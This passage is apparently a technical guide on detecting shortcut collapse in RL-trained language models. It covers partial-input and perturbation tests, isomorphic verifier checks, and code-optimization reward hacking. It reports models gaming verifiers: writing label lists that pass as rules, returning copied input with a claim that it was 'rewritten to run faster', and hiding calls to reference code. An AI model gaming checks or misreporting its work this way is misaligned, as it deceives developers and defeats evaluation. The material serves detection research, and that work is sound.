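A high partial-input score shows only that a policy could have ignored part of the input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models trained on data with high partial-input scores do ignore it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone.

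They then chose test pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or by counting words and short phrases. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walks an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara.

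A model that had learned to read only the hypothesis would keep its old, now wrong, labels on the edited pairs. The full model correctly labeled 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs and about 75% of another 300 from a related task. A word-counting model that saw the whole input correctly labeled 16% and 24%, so the edits didn't simply introduce new words that reveal the label.

The results were uneven, with accuracy of only 42% when the edit changed the label from "neither" to "implies". The model sometimes kept predicting its old label with high confidence. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". That seems right, although they trained RoBERTa on labeled examples, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning has more opportunity to settle on the first behavior that earns reward.

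In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice questions in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. Both versions beat chance when given only the choices. But the GRPO version's advantage over the supervised one was larger when the model also saw the question, so in this small experiment reinforcement learning didn't mainly teach the model to exploit the choices.

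### Guessing the missing question

Capable models can sometimes infer a deleted question from the answer choices, which complicates the test. Given only the choices "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", a model might guess that the question asks for a renewable resource and answer "trees". That takes knowledge of the subject, unlike picking the longest option.

Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of three benchmarks (ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA). They showed the models either the question and choices or the choices alone, with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models scored well above chance from the choices alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It improved accuracy with the question included in 25 of the 36 (the paper's introduction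 gives 27).

They also read the reasoning of three of the models. When a model tried to infer the missing question and then answered correctly, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered wrongly, the figures were 9% and 13%. On ARC, reasoning that relied on shallow cues was associated with wrong answers, but on MMLU no strategy clearly predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

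These counts fit a model that recovers the question and then answers it, but they would also fit one that picks an option first and then makes up a question to suit it, since a question written to suit the correct option will often resemble the original. The reasoning passed three standard checks of whether it reflects the model's choice, but none of them rules out the second explanation. Balepur and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the benchmarks in training.

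A later tool, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), labels a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the choices alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. The best judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of these decisions.

When the question is swapped for a different one, a policy that normally reads the question usually has no reason to reconstruct the original. If a policy still gives its original answer after the swap, it was probably ignoring the question. The new question should come from the same subject, and someone should check that none of the original choices answers it correctly. A hint leaked elsewhere in the prompt could also explain an unchanged answer, so developers should look for leaked hints first.

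### How to delete part of the input

What developers tell a model about a deleted input can change the test's result. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) removed the images from six visual question-answering benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their ordinary accuracy on average. Models often described nonexistent images in detail when asked about them. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories.

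Silent and announced deletion therefore measure different things. Silent deletion is closer to the policy's normal working conditions. Announcing the deletion may make the policy more cautious, so a fall in accuracy could reflect that caution. Both are worth running, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers.

The same study includes a case of partial-input training, in which the researchers fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on that data would do little to teach a policy to use the images. By contrast, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports a benchmark on which removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points, as one would expect when the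 image matters.

When models can answer some test questions without the image, it is safer to keep the whole test and report results separately for those questions and the rest than to discard them. Asadi and colleagues discarded such questions from three benchmarks, which removed about three-quarters of the questions and left scores that are hard to interpret. On one five-choice benchmark, GPT-5.1's score with the images restored fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had kept questions on which the text alone led the models to a wrong answer, so the remaining set was unusually misleading.

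### Testing whether the policy uses retrieved evidence

Many question-answering policies are *search agents*, which write queries, read the retrieved passages and then answer. A reward for correct answers is the same whether the policy got the answer from the passages or already knew it and didn't need to search. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses three interventions to distinguish these cases.

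- In the closed-book test, the policy answers with search turned off. This shows which questions it can answer from memory.
- In the evidence-deletion test, the policy runs as usual until just before its final answer. The researchers then delete the retrieved passages, keep the question and the policy's reasoning, and have the model answer.
- In the fact-replacement test, they take questions that the policy searched for and answered correctly, and change the fact that gives the answer. They report the share of answers that stay the same.

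Evidence deletion can fail to detect that a policy used the evidence. If the policy has already written "the passage says 1912" in its reasoning, it will still answer 1912 after the passage is deleted. Deleting the passages as soon as they arrive avoids this problem. Fact replacement is usually the most informative of the three tests, because a policy that reads its evidence should give one particular new answer.

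Changes in a policy's output probabilities can reveal the influence of evidence even when the answer stays the same. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) compares the probabilities of the policy's next reasoning step and search query with the retrieved text visible and with it masked. If the probabilities barely differ, the policy probably would have taken the same step without the evidence.

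Deletion also has to be complete, since a large collection often states the same fact in several places. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) searched repeatedly with the question, the answer and the original passage. They masked passages until no remaining result gave the answer, so the correct response was to abstain. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for exactly matching the reference answer, it abstained on 3–14%, depending on the seed.

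That drop alone doesn't show that the policy stopped using evidence. The reward gave wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so the policy had an incentive to guess. A more informative result is that every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there.

A policy that uses the evidence can still be following a simple heuristic. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrases of a false claim to the collection and left the original source in place. Agents that had been right switched to the false answer 58–73% of the time. They also searched less, and the drop was the same when the eight added passages were true, which suggests that they stop at the first passage that states an answer. A policy that does this would pass all three Search-G1 tests. When agents retrieved the original source, they gave the false answer only 25–34% of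 the time, so the main weakness was in searching rather than in reading.

### A policy that moved from one shortcut to the next

Closing one shortcut can lead a policy to another. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical questions using a search tool. The reward was:

reward = correctness × (1 + checker score) + format penalty

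The checker, GPT-4o-mini, split each answer into separate claims. Each claim scored +1 if the retrieved passages supported it, 0 if they were neutral and −1.5 if they contradicted it, multiplied by the checker's confidence. The checker score was the average of these values.

Answers soon shrank from 394 characters to 130. At full confidence, the checker gives an answer with four supported claims and one contradicted claim a score of (4 − 1.5)/5 = 0.5, while an answer with a single supported claim scores 1, so saying less was safer. The share of supported claims can't be used to detect this problem because it rises as well. Developers need to count how many of the reference answer's points each answer covers. They could also cut each of the starting model's answers down to its safest sentence and measure how much of the gain in reward this reproduces.

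Ji and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers, and the average length recovered to 216 characters, but the policy then answered from memory without searching in 98% of samples. Counting searches is enough to detect this. Comparing the policy's answers with the starting model's closed-book answers shows whether they are any better.

When a bonus of 0.1 for searching was then added, the search rate rose to 96.6%, while answers shortened again to 141 characters. The search count is no longer good evidence that the policy uses what it retrieves, since it earns the bonus whether or not it reads the results. To test this, developers can return passages retrieved for a different question and check whether the answer changes.

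The team then limited the number of searches, checks and turns for each question, and 64.4% of the answers came out in Chinese, although all the training data were in English. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the checker, which worked in English and was less likely to find contradictions in Chinese text. A language detector finds the switch immediately. To test the explanation, developers could translate the answers into English and run the checker again. If it finds more contradictions, the switch to Chinese was hiding them. Ji and colleagues eliminated the Chinese answers by adding an instruction to answer in English and retraining from scratch.

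The order of events may not be typical, because each configuration had only one training run. The shortcuts also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B didn't switch languages with the same checker, but only half of its outputs had the required answer tags. With a local medical classifier in place of GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B took none of these shortcuts during training. But the resulting policy made no searches on one set of 85 test questions. Its rate of supported claims there was automatically 0% because it hadn't searched, although its answers were at least as close to the references as those from the other configurations. Reports should therefore include search counts with any measure of support.

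### Reading an ablation table

This invented example shows a complete set of results. A policy answers 1,000 factual questions, retrieving five passages for each. The passages for each question contain the correct answer. The developers save the passages from the ordinary run and reuse them, so that removing a question doesn't change what the search returns. Accuracy is always the share of answers that match the original correct answer, and "same answer" is the share that match the ordinary run.

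| Run | Policy: accuracy | Policy: same answer | Starting model: accuracy | Starting model: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 60% | – | 45% | – |
| Ordinary input, second run | 60% | 94% | 45% | 90% |
| Question deleted | 9% | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Question swapped | 3% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Passages deleted | 55% | 86% | 31% | 52% |
| Passages swapped | 53% | 84% | 26% | 44% |
| Correct fact replaced | 52% | 82% | 15% | 38% |

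On ordinary input, fine-tuning added 15 points. The second run shows that 6% of the policy's answers change by chance.

Deleting or swapping the question changes nearly all of the policy's answers. The policy therefore uses the question, and it can't be following a rule such as "give the first name in the top passage", because that rule would produce the same answers as before.

Deleting the passages lowers the policy's score by only 5 points, compared with 14 for the starting model. Without passages, fine-tuning added 24 points (from 31% to 55%), more than it added with them. So the policy got better at answering without evidence and now gains less from having it. Confirming this requires checking how often the starting model refuses to answer without passages. If it refuses often, some of the 24 points may only mean that the policy has stopped refusing.

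Swapping in unrelated passages keeps the input looking normal, so the model is less likely to refuse because text is missing. The pattern is the same. The policy keeps 84% of its answers when all its passages are about something else, compared with 44% for the starting model.

Replacing the correct fact in the retrieved text gives the clearest result. The policy still repeats its old answer 82% of the time. If it gives the new fact only 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the starting model, then fine-tuning has made the model much less likely to answer from the text it retrieves.

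Finally, the developers train a fresh copy of the starting model without any passages, and it scores 54%. Training without passages therefore reproduces (54 − 45)/(60 − 45), or 60%, of the gain, which explains why training gave the policy little incentive to use them.

The policy answers mostly from memory, which is a failure if its developers wanted answers based on documents. Whether it has collapsed into a simple heuristic depends on what it remembers. If its answers match the nearest-training-answer baseline on most questions, the policy is probably repeating answers from its training data. If they match on only a few, the policy is using broader knowledge, and no short rule describes its behavior.

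## Changing the input so that the heuristic and the task disagree

Exposing a policy that picks whichever option shares the most words with the question requires inputs where that rule gives the wrong answer. Deleting or swapping the question can't expose it.

Ordinary test sets contain few inputs on which the heuristic and the task disagree. If the heuristic is right on 95% of a test set, a policy that always follows it scores 95%, the same as a policy that does the task but makes a mistake on one input in twenty. On the inputs where the heuristic is wrong, the first policy scores 0% and the second probably scores about 95%.

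Training data have the same gap. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a proxy goal, such as going to the corner of a maze, usually leads to the same behavior as the true goal, such as finding the cheese. They proved that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in at most a share ε of training situations, a policy that always pursues the proxy can come within ε of the best possible average reward.

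A *perturbation test* changes the input, or the check on the output, so that a real solution still works but the heuristic fails.

### Early perturbation tests

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a well-known early example for the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The paper reports that the training set of MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, has 2,158 examples that support the rule "if the first sentence contains every word of the second, answer 'implies'" and only 261 that contradict it. This rule, or a narrower version of it, fails on half of the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS, which were generated from templates. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it.

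Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on pairs where the rule works. On pairs where it fails, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. Guessing would give about 50%, so scores near zero are much better evidence of a heuristic than scores near 50% would be. Human accuracy on a sample was similar for both kinds of pair (75% and 77% for crowd workers).

Models with nearly the same score on an ordinary test set can differ greatly on such a test. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Developers therefore need to test the particular policy they plan to use, even if an earlier model trained the same way passed.

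*Contrast sets* apply the idea to existing test questions. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers make small edits to questions from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer, and measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, with a consistency of 39%.

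The best-known example from reinforcement learning is an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

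An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Without this comparison, accidental hits can look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

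### A procedure for perturbation tests

1. Write down what the heuristic would output on each changed input before running the policy. Otherwise it is tempting to count every failure as evidence of collapse.
2. Change one thing. Make a control edit of similar size that leaves the heuristic and the task in agreement.
3. Establish the correct output for each changed input, and discard any input on which it matches the heuristic's.
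4. Check that people or the starting model can still do the task. For mathematics problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used a separate strong model for this. Its answers often stayed the same on more than 95% of paraphrased problems, and typically on less than 10% of those with changed numbers, as they should.
5. Count how often the policy gives the correct output, the heuristic's output, or neither.

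The last step matters because accuracy alone can't distinguish a policy that follows the heuristic from one that can't cope with the changed inputs. Here are some invented results:

| Model | Correct output | Heuristic's output | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Policy A | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Policy B | 15% | 10% | 75% |

Policy A probably follows the heuristic. Policy B is just as inaccurate, but its errors rarely match the heuristic's, so the developers should look for another cause.

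### Moving the key fact

To test whether a summarizer has collapsed into lead-k, which copies the first k sentences, developers can take an article that opens with its key fact, move that fact to the end, and fix any pronouns or references the move breaks. Lead-k then misses the fact, while a real summarizer still includes it. As a control, developers can move a minor detail instead.

In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) used a cruder version on BanditSum, a summarizer trained by reinforcement learning to select sentences from news articles. They shuffled or reversed the sentences in each article, or inserted a sentence from another article at the top. The scores are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

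| Test articles | Lead-3 | BanditSum | BanditSum trained on shuffled articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 32.7 | 33.9 | 30.9 |
| Shuffled | 22.8 | 26.2 | 29.7 |
| Reversed | 17.9 | 20.7 | 29.8 |
| Unrelated first sentence | 27.7 | 31.7 | 30.0 |

With the articles reversed, lead-3 lost 14.7 points and BanditSum lost 13.1. The version trained on shuffled articles lost only 1.1, so the reversed articles were still possible to summarize. BanditSum clearly relied on position, and more than 68% of the sentences it selected came from the first three. But it wasn't simply lead-3, because it lost 2.1 points when the first sentence was unrelated, while lead-3 lost 5.0.

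Developers can also test the policy on existing articles whose key facts come near the end. On the 100 test articles whose summary content came latest, lead-3 scored 20.2 and BanditSum 21.6, while the best possible choice of three sentences scored 42.2. The articles hadn't been edited for the test, so odd wording can't explain the low scores.

Language models can neglect the middle of long documents, so the fact is worth moving to the middle as well as to the end. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries were less faithful when important documents were in the middle of the input.

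Moving one fact is also easier to interpret than shuffling everything. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, shuffling the source's sentences raised a Llama-3-8B model's coverage of the content from 0.843 to 0.891. But it also increased the measured bias toward the beginning and how often summaries changed the source's framing, so it is hard to tell which change in the input caused which effect.

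### Making a copied sentence false

Copying is harder to test with ordinary articles because copied sentences are usually true. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 systems extracted from news articles. About 30% had some problem, such as a pronoun with no clear referent, but only about 5% had errors that made the summary say something the article didn't support. Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, had the fewest problems. To penalize copying, developers therefore have to write sources that contain a sentence that is false in context.

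Suppose a policy has to summarize this invented article: "The mayor will resign on Friday. So said a letter that spread widely on Monday. The letter was a forgery." No single sentence is an adequate summary, and copying the first gives a false report. In the control version, the last sentence is "The mayor's office confirmed the letter." A policy that copies the first sentence gives the same summary for both versions, but that summary is true only for the control. The summary needs a limit of about one sentence, because a policy that can copy all three will pass the test.

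### Testing position and keyword rules

To test whether a model chooses multiple-choice answers by position, developers can move the correct answer to a different option. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model counterpart to the CoinRun experiment. They used GRPO to train models on 1,266 math questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

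When trained with the answer positions shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A 33% of the time. When trained with the answer always at A, it got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B also largely collapsed into choosing A, but larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same reward, so a policy won't necessarily adopt a perfect shortcut when one is available.

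Some of the models could still do the math, so someone who read only their reasoning could easily miss the collapse. In one answer, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the difference between two prices was $2, which was option D, and then chose A. According to a judge model, on 66% of questions this model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. A stricter check that compared only the final number in the reasoning put the figure at 19%.

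Swapping two options also shows whether a model prefers an option's content or its position. Mishra and colleagues asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. The Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained on questions whose answer was always A chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. This was only one prompt, but the swap shows that the model was choosing by letter.

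A position rule can apply to evidence as well as to answer options. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of a passage. They scored its answers to new questions by word overlap with the correct answer, on a 100-point scale. It scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was elsewhere. Its overall score was 37.5, while a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions scored 85.1, so the smaller training set did not cause the low score.

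To test for a keyword rule, developers can use the keyword in an input where the rule gives the wrong answer. If a policy seems to answer "contradicts" whenever the second sentence contains "not", they can test it with the pair "The shop is closed on Sundays" and "The shop is not open on Sundays". The correct answer is "implies". The control edit replaces "not open" with "shut".

### Isomorphic perturbation testing

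Changing the check instead of the input avoids confusing the policy with unfamiliar text. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) introduced one such method, *isomorphic perturbation testing*. The paper uses SLR-Bench, a set of logic tasks in which a model sees descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a short general rule that explains the labels.

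An ordinary verifier checks only whether the model's output gives the listed trains the right labels. A model can pass by writing out the labels without finding a rule. To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, keep all the attributes and labels the same, and check the same output again. The renamed task is *isomorphic* to the original, meaning that it has the same structure. Their smallest example has two trains:

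| | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has car0, which is red; train1 has car1, which is blue | t1 has c1, which is red; t2 has c2, which is blue |
| Correct labels | train0 eastbound, train1 westbound | t1 eastbound, t2 westbound |
| Rule: "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes |
| List: "train0 is eastbound; train1 is westbound" | Passes | Fails, because it doesn't label t1 eastbound |

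An output counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. The test needs only the model's final output, so it works on closed models. It also catches lists written to look like rules. In one task, for example, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars, each identified by name.

Renaming leaves colors and other attributes the same, so an output that lists each eastbound train by its full description would still pass. Checking the output on new trains that follow the intended rule would usually catch this.

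Helff and colleagues ran each model once on 1,000 tasks across 20 difficulty levels. The last column gives the share of tasks in the five hardest levels that each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Hardest tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
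| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | 0 | 0 | 0% and 2% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

The paper's text reports 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, though its table adds up to 41 and 459. For GPT-5 mini, the text reports 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort, while the table adds up to 83 at high effort. GPT-5 nano produced about three-quarters of all the shortcuts, but even excluding it, shortcuts were much more common on harder tasks.

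On the hardest five levels, the ordinary verifier would have scored GPT-5 nano above GPT-5, at about 77% to about 50%. But GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% of tasks and passed another 74% with a shortcut, while nearly all of GPT-5's passes came from real rules.

Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra reasoning to find ways around the verifier. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-5 mini also solved many more hard tasks at high effort than at low effort, so more reasoning apparently helped it find both rules and shortcuts.

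All the shortcuts came from models trained with RLVR, but we can't conclude from this comparison that RLVR caused them. The models differ in many other ways, and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts. The third, Olmo 3.1 32B, had more RLVR training than Olmo 3 32B and produced 13.

Helff and colleagues got better causal evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. The first copy earned reward from the ordinary check and the second from the check with renamed objects. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the ordinary check kept rising while the score with renamed objects leveled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second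 run, the gap stayed near zero.

This is good evidence that a weak verifier can teach a model to use shortcuts. But there was only one run with each verifier, and all the tasks came from one benchmark, so the results don't show how common such shortcuts are in other kinds of reasoning.

Developers can also test the verifier before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) probes verifiers for faults that a policy could exploit. In the train tasks, submitting a list of labels would have revealed the problem. Hidden tests serve a similar purpose for programs.

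### When a perturbation test misleads

A policy may fail on changed inputs only because they are unnatural. Image-recognition researchers have struggled with this problem for years. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another and counted how often people and networks named each. Of the answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, an image-recognition network. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the test was flawed because the texture took up more of the image and carried information about color and shape. In text, an inserted keyword or an oddly placed sentence could be too conspicuous in the same way.

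*Inoculation* helps show why a policy fails. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) trains the model further on a few changed examples, then retests it on the original and changed test sets. If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the changed set, the model itself may have a weakness. Even when inoculation succeeds, the original policy may well have been following the heuristic.

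The extra training may also fix the behavior only on familiar inputs. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for another 200 steps with the options shuffled, which restored some of them on math questions. But on 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time.

A policy may also fail because the change made the task harder. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 competition math problems so that the original method of solution no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals and 78% on these versions. It scored 95% on other edited versions that the original method could still solve. Reuse of memorized methods seems to explain only some of the errors, though the scores alone look like strong evidence for it. When the researchers read 20 errors, they attributed only about 40% of o1-mini's,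 and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, to memorization.

One of their problems shows why it helps to write down the heuristic's answer in advance. The original asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited version puts the three in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third, which makes the answer 1/36. An answer of 1/12 suggests the model solved the original problem, while an answer of 1/30 is probably just a mistake.

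Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the policy may have learned a different heuristic that happens to work on the changed inputs. According to Gardner and colleagues, contrast sets can show that a model doesn't follow the correct rule, but they can't confirm that it follows the rule everywhere. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data but left out pairs in which a passive first sentence implies the second, BERT got every such pair wrong. It had probably learned that a passive first sentence never implies the second.

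A policy may also use the heuristic only when the task is hard. At high effort, GPT-5 mini used shortcuts on about 8% of all the train tasks but on 24% of those in the hardest five levels. In a related result, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that correct answers to problems that were initially hard for a model came with worse reasoning than correct answers to easy ones. A perturbation test made only from easy inputs would miss such a heuristic.

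An overall average can hide a policy's reliance on the heuristic on hard inputs. If the policy follows the heuristic on 5% of easy inputs and 80% of hard ones, and four-fifths of the test inputs are easy, the overall rate is only 20%. Developers can avoid this by grouping inputs by the starting model's success rate on the original versions, then reporting how often the policy follows the heuristic in each group.

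## Detecting copied programs, trivial edits and hard-coded answers in code

Policies that write code usually earn reward by passing tests. A program can pass without doing the task if it is a copy of the input, differs from it only trivially, or contains the expected answers. Developers can check for all three by comparing programs and running them, so collapse is easier to establish in code than in summaries or chat.

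### A code optimizer that returned its input

In the clearest documented case, Ramasubramanian and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, for speeding up slow C++ programs from programming contests without changing their behavior. An output that failed to compile or failed any test earned a reward of zero. Any other output earned its speedup, the original program's running time divided by the new one's, so a copy of the input earned 1.

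Before this training, 74.4% of the model's outputs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The team trained the model with GRPO, with RLOO (a similar method that compares each rollout with the average of the others on the same input), and with TailRL, their own method for learning from rare high rewards. They ran each method three times.

Under GRPO and RLOO, the share of outputs that passed every test rose above 98%, and the average reward settled just under 1. On new programs, the best of 1,024 samples averaged 0.98 times the original speed for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO, compared with 7.7 times for TailRL. GRPO and RLOO would have appeared to work very well if judged only by pass rate.

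The outputs confirm the copying. For one contest program, the best of 64 outputs from the GRPO policy and the best from the RLOO policy both reproduced the input byte for byte. GRPO's copy came with a note that the code "has been rewritten to run faster". The starting model's best output for the same program ran 5.05 times as fast as the original, so the model could already speed up this program before training.

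TailRL's best output ran 27 times as fast as the original but used the same algorithm. It skipped a step that set a table of about a million entries to zero, and it used lighter input and output routines. Both edits would probably work on many contest programs, so TailRL's policy may partly follow a heuristic of its own. A script that makes those two edits to every program would be a useful baseline.

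### Why copying won

If every wrong output was an attempt at a faster program, attempts made up 76.5% of outputs (74.4% wrong plus 2.1% successful), and about 2.7% of them succeeded. For attempts to earn as much on average as copying, the successful ones would have to be more than 36 times as fast as the original. If half of the wrong outputs were failed copies instead, the success rate would be 5.3% and the break-even speedup about 19 times.

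The starting model fell far short of both figures. Even its best of 1,024 samples was typically at most about twice as fast as the original. At a speedup of 2, the average attempt earns about 0.05, so copying earns about 18 times as much.

Copying was still a poor policy by average reward, which GRPO and RLOO try to maximize. TailRL's policy reached an average reward of 2.92, counting failures as zero, and its reward was still rising when training stopped. GRPO and RLOO settled at about a third of that. This fits the usual explanation that training reinforces what the policy already samples often. At the start of training, with sixteen rollouts per program, at most about 29% of groups would contain a faster program, while the average group would contain almost four correct programs that were no faster.

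Before training, developers can compare the reward for each trivial output, such as an empty program or a copy of the input, with the average reward of the starting model's real attempts. If a trivial output earns much more, collapse is a serious risk.

Changing the reward can remove the advantage of copying, but the change has to affect copies differently from failures. Subtracting 1 from every reward has no effect, because GRPO and RLOO use only the differences between rollouts' rewards. Rewarding only speedup above 1 would give both copies and failures zero reward. But then at least 71% of groups would initially contain only zeros, and the policy would learn nothing from them. The policy would also get no reward for learning to write correct code, so this scheme probably suits a stronger starting model.

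### GPU kernels that call the reference program

The same problem occurs in models trained to write GPU *kernels*, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The policy receives a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to replace its operations with faster kernels.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave each correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup over the reference. A program that simply calls the reference runs at the same speed, so it would earn about 1.3. The starting model, QwQ-32B, was correct in 11% of its attempts and averaged 0.08 times the reference speed, with failures counted as zero, for an average reward of about 0.11. After training, it was correct in 46% and averaged 0.40 times the reference speed, for an average reward of about 0.54. Its genuine kernels therefore earned less than half of what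 calling the reference would have. Both sets of results use the best kernel from eight rounds of revision, so a typical single kernel would have scored even lower.

Baronio and colleagues often saw this shortcut in early experiments with a smaller model. Some outputs copied the reference and others inherited its code. The least obvious ones contained a broken kernel and an instruction to run the reference if the kernel failed. They suggest that when a model can't write correct kernels, only these shortcuts receive any reward, so training strongly reinforces them. They switched to a more capable model and gave zero reward to any output that contained PyTorch's own operations or the keywords used for the other shortcuts.

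Searching a program's text takes little compute, but it can fail to detect that some code never runs. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier model, AutoTriton. Its training gave zero reward to any program without the marker that declares a kernel in the Triton language, but about 10% of its outputs on one set of tasks still used shortcuts, such as declaring a kernel and never calling it. Liu and colleagues recorded which kernels ran and marked an output as incorrect if none did. Without this check, their own model stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

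### Trivial edits that count as improvements

A policy can write a real kernel that makes almost no difference, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization". In one example, the policy wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left all the compute-intensive operations to PyTorch. The program was correct and at least as fast as the reference, so it counted as a success.

Raising the threshold for success helps expose this. The table shows the share of outputs that were correct and reached each speed on tasks that chain several operations. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of successes lost at the higher threshold.

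| Model | At least as fast as the reference | At least 1.2 times as fast | Successes below 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% | 70% |
| Starting model for Dr. Kernel-8B | 8.8% | 5.6% | 36% |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 57% |
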